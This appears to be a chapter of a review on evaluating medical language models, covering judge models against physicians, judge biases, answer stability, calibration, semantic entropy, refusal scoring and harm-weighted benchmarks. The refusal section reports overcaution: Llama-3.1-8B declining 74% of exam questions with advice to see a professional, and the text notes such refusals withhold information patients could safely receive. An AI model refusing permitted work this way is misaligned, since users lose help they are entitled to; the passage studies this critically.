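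Judge models grade answers much faster than physicians do, but they still cost money. *MedHELM* uses a jury of three judge models for its 13 free-text benchmarks. At May 2025 prices, it estimates that judging nine models' answers would cost at most $7,300, compared with $4,400 for running those models on all 35 benchmarks.

A model judge also applies one standard to every answer, which a large and changing group of physicians can't do. But a fault in that standard affects every score.

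### Setting up a judge

The tester first writes a prompt that tells the judge what to look for and how to mark it. *Artificial Authority*, a review of judges in health care, describes a project in which GPT-4o marked medical answers from 0 to 3. Its average error against the experts' marks was 1.20 points with the initial prompt, 0.94 after the researchers added examples that experts had marked, and 0.62 after they added scoring guidelines. A tester should measure such improvements on answers that weren't used to write the prompt, or the measured error will be too low.

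The judge then receives the question, the answer, and either a reference answer or a criterion, but not the name of the model that wrote the answer. Only 6 of the 134 studies gave the judge retrieved documents, so most judges rely on what they learned in training, like the closed-book models they grade.

The grader gives its verdict in a fixed format, such as "met" or "not met", so that a script can add up the points. The tester needs a rule for verdicts that the script can't read. Zheng and colleagues count them as "not met", so the tested model loses points for the grader's mistake.

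The tester should also use one exact version of the judge throughout. Yan and colleagues name the release of GPT-4.1 dated 14 April 2025. An undated name may point to a different model a few months later, so the old and new scores would no longer be comparable.

Finally, physicians grade a sample of the same answers. For Med Evidence Bench, Zhao and colleagues drew three questions for each of 53 diseases and had one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answer them. Three senior physicians who hadn't worked on the rubrics graded every criterion without seeing one another's verdicts or the judge's. To get a human score to compare with the judge's, the researchers scored each physician against the other two, with a fourth physician deciding where those two disagreed.

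They count the judge as passing if its agreement score is at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% interval includes the physicians' average. The interval rule makes it easier for a poor judge to pass when the sample is small, because the interval is wider. A sample of one model's answers also can't show whether the judge grades another model's answers differently.

### Macro-F1 and the HealthBench grader

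The agreement score that Zhao and colleagues use, macro-F1, is also the one that OpenAI reports for HealthBench. It calculates an F1 score for each verdict separately and averages the two:

> F1 for a verdict = 2 × both / (2 × both + judge only + physician only)
>
> macro-F1 = (F1 for "met" + F1 for "not met") / 2

Here "both" is the number of cases where the judge and the physician both gave that verdict, and the other two terms count the cases where only one of them did. In the earlier example of 100 answers, two graders both said "met" 88 times, both said "not met" twice, and disagreed ten times. F1 is 176/186, or 0.95, for "met" and 4/14, or 0.29, for "not met". Macro-F1 is therefore 0.62, although the graders agreed on 90% of the answers. Macro-F1 gives the rare verdict as much weight as the common one, which is useful when the aim is to find faults.

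HealthBench's original grader, GPT-4.1, has a macro-F1 of 0.709 against physicians. In *MeditronFO*, a project that trains open medical models, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) scored each physician against the others who had graded the same case and found a macro-F1 of 0.672. GPT-4.1 therefore agreed with physicians slightly more than they agreed with one another.

Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that 0.709 probably reflects the physicians' disagreement, which limits how high any grader can score, rather than a weakness of the model. Their own figures imply a higher limit. Suppose two physicians grade every case, disagree on 22.5% of cases and say "met" 77% of the time. A grader that matched every unanimous verdict would then have a macro-F1 between 0.80 and about 0.86, depending on how it graded the cases where the physicians disagreed. One physician scored against the other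 would get about 0.68, close to the measured 0.672. GPT-4.1 must therefore have contradicted the physicians on a fair number of cases where they agreed.

Newer graders do better. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, compares nine grader configurations with physicians' verdicts on 997 criteria. The graders had balanced F1 scores of 0.795 to 0.851, while physicians scored 0.756 against each other. The top grader was Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, with its reasoning turned off. GPT-6.1 Sol, which had the highest MedQA score in October, came last, so exam results are evidently a poor guide to choosing a grader.

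### Other comparisons with physicians

*MedHELM* compares its jury of language models with clinicians by intraclass correlation, which measures how consistently raters separate good answers from bad ones and is 1 when they do so identically. The correlation was 0.47 between the jury and the clinicians, and 0.43 among the clinicians themselves. The paper concludes that the jury can stand in for clinicians, but the evidence is thin, because it comes from 56 answers and the 95% interval for the jury's correlation runs from 0.10 to 0.69.

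BERTScore also beat the clinicians in this test, with 0.44, and on the 25 answers from a question-answering set it beat the jury as well, by 0.67 to 0.63. Because BERTScore gave nearly identical scores to true and reversed medical conclusions in *MedMeta*, doing well on this test does not establish that a grader understands medicine. Each rater's scores were also rescaled to the same average and spread before they were compared, so a jury that gave every answer two points too many would have got the same result.

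Yan and colleagues compared two ways of using a judge on LiveMedBench. In one, GPT-4.1 checked each answer against a list of criteria. In the other, a judge gave the whole answer a single score. Two physicians graded 50 cases with 292 criteria. The criteria-based scores correlated with the physicians' scores at 0.54, and the single scores at 0.26. The single scores tended to be too high, and that judge missed dangerous errors such as ignored contraindications. Separate criteria are probably better, but with 50 cases the confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 0.31 to 0.71 for the criteria and −0.02 to 0.50 for the single scores.

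GPT-4.1's macro-F1 was higher on LiveMedBench (0.76) than on HealthBench, but the two LiveMedBench physicians scored 0.89 against each other. The same judge looks better than physicians on HealthBench and clearly worse on LiveMedBench, mainly because the physicians agreed much more on LiveMedBench.

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, the most thorough of these studies, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) built MedQADE from 3,800 German medical flashcards, each with short answers from five models. Ten physicians and nine judge models marked the answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise. All ten physicians graded a core of 200 questions. The average physician had a kappa of 0.709 against the consensus of the other nine. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 against the consensus of all ten,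 and the other judges ranged from 0.327 to 0.616. The best five-judge vote beat Gemini 3 Flash alone by only 0.001, even though the researchers had picked that combination using the same 200 questions.

The physicians' median abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. Seven of the nine judges abstained on at most 0.51% of answers, and Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini never did. A judge may have more relevant knowledge than a physician working outside their specialty, so abstaining less isn't necessarily a fault. But if a judge never abstains, the tester can't use its abstentions to decide which verdicts a physician should check.

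Across the studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, judges agreed with experts on 66% to 96% of items. Agreement was usually higher on narrow, well-defined tasks. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, for example, a judge sorted answers to surgery questions into four categories and matched the physicians 93.1% of the time (kappa 0.852). The rate also depends on how agreement is defined. One judge in the review agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority only 51% of the time.

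### How grading errors distort a comparison

Physicians' disagreements on HealthBench largely average out over thousands of cases, but a model grader's errors may not, because they may all favour one kind of answer. This can happen even when the grader agrees with physicians as often as they agree with one another, so that level of agreement is a weak guarantee of accurate scores, especially when the physicians often disagree.

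If each answer is simply right or wrong, the effect is easy to calculate:

> observed score = true share × acceptance of right answers + (1 − true share) × acceptance of wrong answers

Suppose that two models are each right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 95% of their right answers. One model writes tersely and the other fluently, and the judge is more easily taken in by fluent mistakes:

| | Terse model | Fluent model |
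|---|---|---|
| Truly right | 60% | 60% |
| Right answers accepted | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 5% | 20% |
| Observed score | 0.57 + 0.02 = 59% | 0.57 + 0.08 = 65% |

The fluent model leads by six points, although the two are equally accurate. If the terse model were right 65% of the time, it would score 63.5% and still come second. The judge grades 95% of the terse model's answers correctly and 89% of the fluent model's, so a validation that pooled the two would show 92% accuracy and hide the difference. Collecting more questions wouldn't help, since it would only make the false lead look more certain.

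A tester who knows the judge's error rates for each model can undo the distortion:

> true share = (observed score − acceptance of wrong answers) / (acceptance of right answers − acceptance of wrong answers)

For the fluent model this is (0.65 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20), or 60%. Physicians have to grade a sample of answers to measure the judge's error rates. If they read about 125 of the fluent model's answers, they would find around 50 wrong ones. If the judge had accepted 10 of those, the 95% interval for its acceptance of wrong answers would run from 11% to 33%, and the corrected score could lie anywhere between about 52% and 64%. That range is too wide to rank models with similar scores, but it would show that the six-point lead may not be real.

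Choosing the judge that agrees most with experts can also be a mistake if the aim is to catch dangerous errors. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, tested six open models as judges of German hospital texts rather than of answers to questions. When flagging errors in letters to cancer patients, the judges caught between 13% and 90% of the harmful ones, depending on the model and prompt. The judge that caught 90% had the lowest chance-corrected agreement with the experts, probably because it also raised many false alarms.

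### The same answers under a different grader

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model, to grade HealthBench answers, and checked how its marks compared with those of other graders. They had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b answer the questions, then graded those answers with Gemma and again with Qwen3-30B-A3B. OpenAI had already published scores for the same model at the same reasoning setting, with GPT-4.1 as the grader:

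| Grader | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI's own run) | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

Qwen scored the same answers 9.4 points higher than Gemma did on the full benchmark, 15.8 points higher on Hard and 5.9 points higher on Consensus. The comparison with GPT-4.1 is less direct because OpenAI's run produced different answers. But gpt-oss-120b scored higher under Gemma than in OpenAI's run at the highest reasoning setting, on both the full benchmark and Hard, so the researchers attribute the gap to the grader.

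Adding or subtracting a constant would not convert Gemma's scores into GPT-4.1's. Subtracting 6.9 points would make the two match on the full benchmark, but would leave Gemma's scores 4.7 points too high on Hard and 13.3 points too low on Consensus. Gemma is more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the criteria that physicians wrote for particular conversations, and stricter on the 34 general criteria in Consensus.

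The usual validation did not reveal this. Gemma's macro-F1 against physicians is 0.698, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 0.709. Both figures come from the 34 consensus criteria, the only ones for which OpenAI published several physicians' verdicts. Most of HealthBench's points depend on the other criteria.

Using the same grader for every model makes a comparison fairer, but the ranking may still depend on the choice of grader. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also had judges choose the better of two answers, one from EuroLLM-9B and one from a version they had trained further on medical data. The retrained version won 34.2% of the comparisons with Qwen3.8-27B as the judge, 50.5% with Gemma and 70.7% with Muse-Glimmer-30B. Depending on the judge, the medical training could appear to have harmed the model, made no difference or greatly improved it.

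Two judges can agree on most verdicts and still rank models differently if the few they dispute carry a lot of points. Gumus found that a second judge agreed with the first on 94% of criteria for models that search the literature, but the ranking of the models still changed. Most of the disagreement was about a four-point penalty for citing an irrelevant source.

Small differences in quality are particularly hard to grade consistently. Farrow and colleagues had three strong models from different companies grade the same pairs of HealthBench answers, each pair consisting of an original and a copy with an inserted error. All three agreed on whether the original scored higher than, lower than or the same as the copy for only 37.7% of the pairs.

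### Biases, and how to look for them

Li and colleagues list several biases of judge models that are unrelated to medicine. Judges may favour longer answers, reward fluent text despite factual errors, treat an assertive tone as a sign of professional credibility, or prefer the output of related models. When comparing two answers, a judge may also favour the one presented first.

Few researchers test for these biases. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found no bias testing in 36 of 49 studies. Only one study had tested whether the judge favored longer answers, and only two whether it favored its own output. In 27 studies, every judge was a GPT model, and comparing GPT judges with one another won't reveal mistakes they share.

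MedQADE provides some evidence that judge models favour their own answers. Five of its nine judges had also written answers, and four of those five accepted their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from other model families accepted the same answers. However, the calculation doesn't correct for each judge's general leniency, so part of the difference may come from judges that are lenient with all answers.

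In *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, GPT-4 graded replies to patients' messages and gave a GPT-4-based bot higher marks than clinicians. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 recognised its own style. But models from Google and Meta also scored the bot higher on completeness, correctness, clarity and empathy, so a general bias towards model-written text is at least as likely an explanation. The bot's replies may also have been better in some respects.

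Pakull and colleagues tested for order effects by showing every judge each pair of hospital discharge summaries twice, with the order swapped. The judges reversed their choice for 17% to 34% of the pairs, and all six tended to prefer the summary written by a model to the one written by a person. In MeditronFO's comparisons, a choice that changes with the order counts as a tie.

A tester can look for the other biases by editing an answer in ways that should have a known effect. For example, the constructed answer could be edited like this:

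| Edit | What should happen to the marks | Problem if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Add three polite sentences with no medical content | No change | Preference for length |
| Have the judge model reword the answer, keeping every claim | No change | Preference for its own style |
| Write that cranberry juice will "undoubtedly" clear the infection | No change, since the claim is still false | Preference for a confident tone |
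| Change the dose from 100 mg to 1,000 mg | Lose the points for treatment | Missed medical error |

The edits test the judge's consistency without requiring a physician to grade every version. They should cover many answers, since a judge can pass the test on a single answer by luck.

Using several judges from different companies can also offset their individual biases. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had five open models rate the same medical answers for seven kinds of harm. The judges differed greatly in severity. One gave about twice the jury's average for social harm, and another gave only 40% of the average for false or outdated information. The researchers took the median of the five ratings, which limits the influence of one extreme judge. For ratings of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the median is 0.2, while the average is 0.34. A flaw in the jury was that one of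 the five models had also written the answers.

A median removes the errors of one or two judges but not an error that most of them share.

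## Testing whether answers are stable and confidence is deserved

Most benchmarks score one answer per question, so they don't measure whether the model would give the same answer if asked again, or whether an answer gives the user any sign that it is likely to be wrong. Researchers test stability by repeating the question, and they test confidence by comparing the model's confidence with how often it is right.

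### Repeating the question

The simplest test of stability is to ask exactly the same question more than once. Freyer and colleagues ran each of their 13 decision models, which return a probability for every option, three times on MedQA. Four of them chose the same option every time. Solar Decide did so on only 92.3% of the questions, so about 98 of its 1,273 answers changed at least once. Its accuracy hardly moved (82.6%, 82.3% and 82.8%) because changes from right to wrong roughly offset changes from wrong to right. A repeatable benchmark score therefore doesn't show that a patient would get the same answer each time.

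### The same question in seven forms

A harder test changes the form of the question but keeps the medicine the same. Cocchieri and colleagues gave 11 models each question in seven forms:

- the original question with four options
- the correct option always in position D
- options without letters
- options with Roman numerals
- an instruction to pick the three wrong options
- "None of the provided options" in place of the correct option
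- an open question with no options

They then calculated two scores:

> ReAcc = questions answered correctly in all seven forms / all questions
>
> ReCon = questions given the same answer in all seven forms, right or wrong / all questions

Here is a constructed example with four questions:

| Question | Correct in | Counts for ReAcc | Counts for ReCon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 of 7 forms | Yes | Yes |
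| 2 | 0 of 7, with the same wrong option each time | No | Yes |
| 3 | 6 of 7 | No | No |
| 4 | 5 of 7 | No | No |

The average accuracy is 18/28, or 64%, but ReAcc is 25% and ReCon is 50%. ReAcc is so strict that a model with 95% accuracy on every form would score only about 70% if its errors were independent.

The results below are averages across three question sets: MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical parts of MMLU, a general exam collection. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

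| Model | Average accuracy | ReAcc | ReCon | ReAcc without the "none" form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 58.0% | 62.8% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 45.6% | 50.7% | 68.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7% | 54.1% | 61.2% | 67.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 35.8% | 39.8% | 60.6% |
| Med42-8B | 58.0% | 12.9% | 19.2% | 29.1% |
| MedGemma 4B | 52.1% | 3.3% | 6.2% | 24.9% |

Much of the gap between accuracy and ReAcc comes from the "none" form. ReAcc can't exceed a model's accuracy on its worst form. GPT-5-mini answered 64.1% of the "none" questions correctly, so its ReAcc of 58.0% is close to the maximum possible. MedGemma 4B answered 5.9% of the "none" questions correctly.

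Cocchieri and colleagues treat the seven forms as equivalent in meaning, but the "none" form sometimes changes the question. Suppose the options for the woman with the bladder infection are nitrofurantoin, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, intravenous ceftriaxone and cranberry juice, and nitrofurantoin is marked correct. If "None of the provided options" replaces nitrofurantoin, a model that picks trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole has chosen a defensible treatment but fails both measures. The last column of the table is therefore a fairer guide to stability, and its scores are still 12 to 29 points below average accuracy.

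Each model also answered each form only once, and the reasoning models ran at their default settings, which allow some randomness. Some answers would probably have changed even if the researchers had only repeated the original question. Running the original form seven times would show how often that happens.

GPT-5-mini's ReCon and ReAcc differ by 4.8 points, or 10.3 without the "none" form. This difference is roughly the share of questions that the model answered wrongly in the same way every time.

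### Answering without the question

When Cocchieri and colleagues hid the question, only Gemini 2.5 Flash (52.1%) and GPT-5-mini (51.8%) averaged above 50% on the medical parts of MMLU. On MedQA, the three models tested scored 39% to 44%. The instructions told the models that they had been trained on the dataset and should recall the answer from memory, so these scores mix memory with inference.

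GPT-5-mini's reasoning shows some of each, and some luck. From options that included a foot brace, forefoot surgery and reassurance, it inferred that the patient was probably a baby with an inward-turning foot, and correctly chose reassurance. On another question, about how long a dental material takes to set, it chose "3-4 mins" because it recalled a question about a muscle relaxant, and the answer was scored as correct.

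When the question was hidden, ReAcc was between 0.6% and 9.8%. Cocchieri and colleagues take this as confirmation that the models were using fragile shortcuts. But the "none" form largely guarantees a low score, because a model that can't see the question has little reason to reject three plausible options.

Other stress tests have found similar weaknesses. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from 175 questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without them. GPT-5 still scored 37.7%, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and its score fell to 32.0% when the researchers also shuffled the options. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared GPT-5 with three other leading models on text-only cases. In 5 of 40 cases that tested how models handle a contradiction,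 GPT-5 alone reversed its initially correct judgment.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. A well-calibrated model can still be inaccurate. A model that is 50% confident in every answer and right half the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to trust.

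The Brier score, which dates from 1950 and was first used for weather forecasts, combines both qualities:

> Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence in each answer and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. At 0.9 confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 to the total before averaging, and a wrong one adds 0.81. If a model gives ten answers at 0.9 confidence and nine are right, its score is 0.09. If only seven are right, its score is 0.25, the same as for a model that always reports 0.5.

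Among Freyer and colleagues' decision models, Brier scores ranged from 0.071 for GPT-6 Luna Decisions to 0.178 for Solar Decide Flash.

### Answering only above a cutoff

Confidence is useful if it separates the answers that need checking from those that don't. A clinic might accept answers with a probability of at least 0.90 and send the rest to a physician. The tester then reports coverage, which is the share of answers that meet the cutoff, and the error rate among those answers.

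Freyer and colleagues applied a cutoff of 0.90 to all 13 decision models. These are six of them:

| Decision model | Accuracy on all questions | Coverage at 0.90 | Errors above the cutoff | Error rate above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV 1.13 | 88.3% | 68.9% | 15 of 877 | 1.71% |
| Liquid d1 | 88.4% | 68.1% | 16 of 867 | 1.85% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 89.1% | 77.0% | 26 of 979 | 2.66% |
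| Kev 4B | 67.7% | 15.6% | 6 of 199 | 3.02% |
| Solar Decide | 82.6% | 79.9% | 110 of 1,017 | 10.82% |
| Solar Decide Flash | 72.9% | 59.1% | 96 of 752 | 12.77% |

Models with similar confidence scores can differ widely in accuracy. JEV's answers above the cutoff had an average probability of 0.982, and 98.3% of them were right. Solar Decide's had an average probability of 0.979, but only 89.2% were right. That is one wrong answer in 58 for JEV and one in nine for Solar Decide.

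The cutoff works well for JEV. It sends 396 answers to the physician, 134 of them wrong, so the physician sees 90% of JEV's errors by reading 31% of its answers. With Solar Decide, half of the errors pass the cutoff and don't reach the physician. Kev 4B has the lowest accuracy of all 13 models, but its high probabilities are fairly trustworthy because it rarely gives them.

A cutoff also needs stable probabilities. JEV gave its chosen answer exactly the same probability in all three runs on only 45% of the questions. The average change between runs was small, about 0.015, but an answer at 0.89 in one run and 0.91 in the next would go to a physician only the first time.

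### How to score a refusal

Some models apply their own confidence cutoff by declining to answer. Most benchmarks score a refusal as zero, the same as a wrong answer.

*Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* (Moëll, Farestam and Beskow, 2025) reports an extreme example in which Llama-3.1-8B declined 74% of the questions and advised the user to see a medical professional. On a 535-question exam for doctors, it got 34 answers right, or 6.36%. Guessing among the five options would have scored about 20%. If the refusal rate applies to the whole exam, the model attempted about 139 questions and got 24% of those right. That figure may understate its accuracy, because the researchers also marked replies wrong if they broke the format, for example by leaving out the letter of the option.

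The 6.36% score therefore reflects how often the model refused more than what it knew. Random guesses on the roughly 396 refused questions would have added about 79 correct answers and raised the score to 21%. A scoring rule that rewards random guessing this much is poorly suited to medicine.

Suppose one model answers every question on a 100-question test and gets 70 right and 30 wrong, while another refuses 20 questions and gets 68 right and 12 wrong. The first has the higher accuracy, 70% against 68%, but the second gives fewer than half as many wrong answers. If the test deducted more than a ninth of a mark for each wrong answer, the second would score higher. Benchmark designers therefore have to decide how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer, and scoring both as zero treats them as equally bad.

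A refusal can be the best available answer. In Gu and colleagues' test with the images removed, GPT-4o scored 3.4%, far below the 20% expected from guessing, because it often refused to interpret the missing images. But a model that only tells the woman with the bladder infection to see a doctor withholds information she could safely receive. Reporting the refusal rate alongside accuracy on attempted questions would be much better than reporting a single score, but physicians would still need to judge which refusals were appropriate.

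### Confidence in a free-text answer

Ordinary generative models can also give a confidence for a multiple-choice answer, because they assign a probability to each token they write, including the letter of the answer. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports that GPT-4o's token probabilities distinguished right from wrong exam answers with an AUROC of 0.87. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

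Free-text answers have no fixed list of options to divide the probability among. Testoni and Calixto (2025) point out in *Mind the Gap* that the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length, so nobody can calculate a probability for each. The probability of a single answer is also a misleading measure of confidence, because it depends on wording as well as content. "Nitrofurantoin for five days" and "a five-day course of Macrobid" recommend the same treatment, but the probability of that treatment is split between them and any other phrasings. A model could therefore be certain of the treatment and still give each phrasing a low probability.

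Semantic entropy gets around this by sampling. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, had a model answer the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of words. Software then put two answers in the same group if each implied the other. The entropy measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

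> semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ × ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If seven recommend nitrofurantoin, two trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole and one fosfomycin, the entropy is about 0.80. If all ten differ in meaning, it is about 2.30.

Semantic entropy is designed to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes named the right variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on wording. The models, such as Llama 2, are now old, but researchers still use the method.

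It has two weaknesses that matter for medical advice. First, varied answers aren't always wrong, since all three antibiotics can be reasonable choices. Second, the grouping can be too fine. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the software separated answers that gave a full date from one that gave only the year, which made the model look uncertain when it wasn't. By the same rule, "nitrofurantoin" and "nitrofurantoin for five days" would go into separate groups, because the first doesn't imply the second.

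For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split the answer into claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of new answers to those questions. With this method, the cranberry claim in the constructed answer would get its own score.

### Medical tests of semantic entropy

Testoni and Calixto tested the method on 1,810 multiple-choice questions from 11 specialties with ten open models. Semantic entropy was the best overall of the confidence measures they compared, but its quality varied by specialty and model. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, had the highest AUROC but some of the worst calibration. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B was more accurate than Llama-3.1-70B (about 89% against 85%) but worse calibrated.

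The models in that study wrote long answers, but each ended with the letter of a multiple-choice option, and the researchers grouped the answers by letter. The study therefore doesn't test whether software can group medical answers by meaning.

In a second study, Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, included a small free-text test. They removed the options from MedQA questions, and GPT-5-mini grouped the answers and judged whether they were correct. A clinician agreed with 89% of its judgments. The test covered three models:

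| Model | Accuracy with options | Confidence with options | Accuracy in free text | Confidence in free text | Brier score in free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 89.2% | 92.7% | 69.3% | 90.2% | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-30B | 73.4% | 83.2% | 50.5% | 87.9% | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.6% | 60.0% | 37.1% | 70.8% | 0.32 |

GPT-5.1's accuracy fell by 20 points without the options, but its confidence fell by only 2.5. The other two models' confidence rose. A model that reported its own average accuracy as its confidence in every answer would have had a better Brier score than any of them (0.21 for GPT-5.1).

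Part of the problem may be how the researchers turn entropy into confidence. With four options, they divide the entropy by its maximum, ln 4, and subtract the result from 1. If nine of ten answers agree, the confidence is 0.77. If the answers split evenly between two options, it is 0.5. These values measure agreement, not the chance of being right, so a Brier score based on them penalises the conversion as well as the model. The judge may also have rejected some good answers that differed from the key. Neither problem seems likely to explain why Qwen3-30B's confidence exceeds its accuracy by as much as 37 points.

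### Errors that repeat every time

Repeated sampling can't detect a mistake the model makes every time. If the model answers all ten times that cranberry juice clears the infection, the semantic entropy is 0 and the confidence is 1. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong default answer that all 15 sampled answers agree with in meaning. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 on these errors, slightly worse than chance, compared with 0.88 on other errors.

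Consistent wrong answers aren't rare, at least outside medicine. *Semantic Energy* (2025) looked only at questions on which all of Qwen3-8B's sampled answers had the same meaning. Those answers were wrong about a quarter of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and about 44% of the time on a second set.

Newer models may make the problem worse. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models, each with its reasoning mode on and off, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. The rate rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons, for example from 65% to 77% for the smaller model on a set of hard science questions. Reasoning also made the models more accurate overall, but repeated sampling was less likely to expose the errors that remained. None of the five question sets was specifically medical.

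Catching a self-consistent error takes evidence from outside the model, such as a guideline, a physician or perhaps a model trained differently.

### When the patient's identity changes the answer

The main experiment in *Calibrated?* tested stability and confidence together. Testoni and Calixto took 2,364 MedQA questions about adult patients and added one sentence to each, giving the patient's sexual orientation, religion or both. The added sentence was not supposed to affect the diagnosis or treatment, so a reliable model should give the same answer with the same confidence.

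Accuracy fell for all nine models when the added sentence described the patient as homosexual, and the fall was statistically significant for seven. It ranged from 0.3 points for Llama-3.2-3B to 7.2 points for OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model. But adding any sentence may distract a model, so the fairer comparison is with the sentence that described the patient as heterosexual. That sentence lowered OpenBioLLM's accuracy by 2.7 points, a difference of about 4.6 points. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell by 1.4 points when the patient was described as homosexual and 0.8 points when described as heterosexual, a difference of about 0.6.

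The gap was wider when GPT-5.1 answered in free text, with accuracy falling by 3.8 points with "homosexual" and 0.6 with "heterosexual". In one case, the model first correctly attributed a patient's kidney failure to advanced liver disease. After the researchers added the sentence, it switched to HIV and its confidence stayed high, although nothing in the case suggested an infection.

Confidence often did not fall with accuracy. When multiple-choice questions included the word "homosexual", GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell by 3.1 points, while its average confidence fell by 0.1. A clinic that used a fixed confidence cutoff would therefore accept more wrong answers about gay patients, with no sign that accuracy had dropped.

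Religion had smaller and less consistent effects. Combining it with sexual orientation sometimes made things worse. For example, "homosexual" and "Catholic" together lowered Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B's score by 5.6 points, compared with 2.4 for "homosexual" alone and 1.1 for "Catholic" alone. For GPT-5.1, the combination lowered the score less than "homosexual" alone did.

Testoni and Calixto acknowledge that some of these descriptions correlate with particular health risks, so a slight shift in a model's answer could be statistically justified. They also argue against deleting the descriptions, because real medical notes include them and they are sometimes relevant to care.

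## Scoring answers by the harm they could do

Accuracy, factual precision and the Brier score all give a dangerous mistake the same weight as a trivial one, so a model that gets five vitamin doses slightly wrong scores the same as one that misses five strokes.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends measuring risk as severity multiplied by likelihood instead of counting failures. If a missed stroke is 1,000 times as harmful as a wrong vitamin dose, a model that misses five strokes does as much harm as one that gives 5,000 wrong vitamin doses. The points in a physician's rubric can partly reflect severity, but they also reward things like clear communication, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that an answer is dangerous.

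### A list of possible actions for each case

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that scores answers by the severity of the harm they could do. The paper was first posted in December 2025, and a 2026 revision covers newer models. The benchmark's 100 cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, where a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist replies without seeing the patient. The researchers started with 4,356 consultations from 2023 and 2024 and kept ten from each of ten specialties. Physicians altered incidental details, such as exact ages and lab values, to prevent patients from being identified. Specialists then had to approve every case and its recommended care. In 61% of cases they made small changes or filled in missing details.

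To list what a doctor might do in each case, the researchers asked eight models for both good and bad recommendations. They merged duplicates among the 17,278 suggestions, leaving 4,249 actions, about 42 per case. An action might be ordering a particular blood test, starting a drug at a stated dose, or sending the patient to the emergency department.

Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated every action from 1 to 9:

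| Rating | Judgment | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 8 or 7 | The answer should recommend it | Severe, moderate or mild harm if the answer leaves it out |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | None counted |
| 3, 2 or 1 | The answer should not recommend it | Mild, moderate or severe harm if the answer recommends it |

Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower is an error of commission. One case concerns a woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction to nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and wants to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving the dose more slowly, with drugs to prevent another reaction. Wu and colleagues present Gemini's answer as the weaker one, and its main fault is an error of commission.

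The raters were within two points of one another on 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. By this measure, ratings of 7, 8 and 9 count as agreement even though they mean mild, moderate and severe harm. The researchers therefore counted a harm as severe only when all three raters called it severe, and otherwise lowered it by one level.

### From free text to a weighted score

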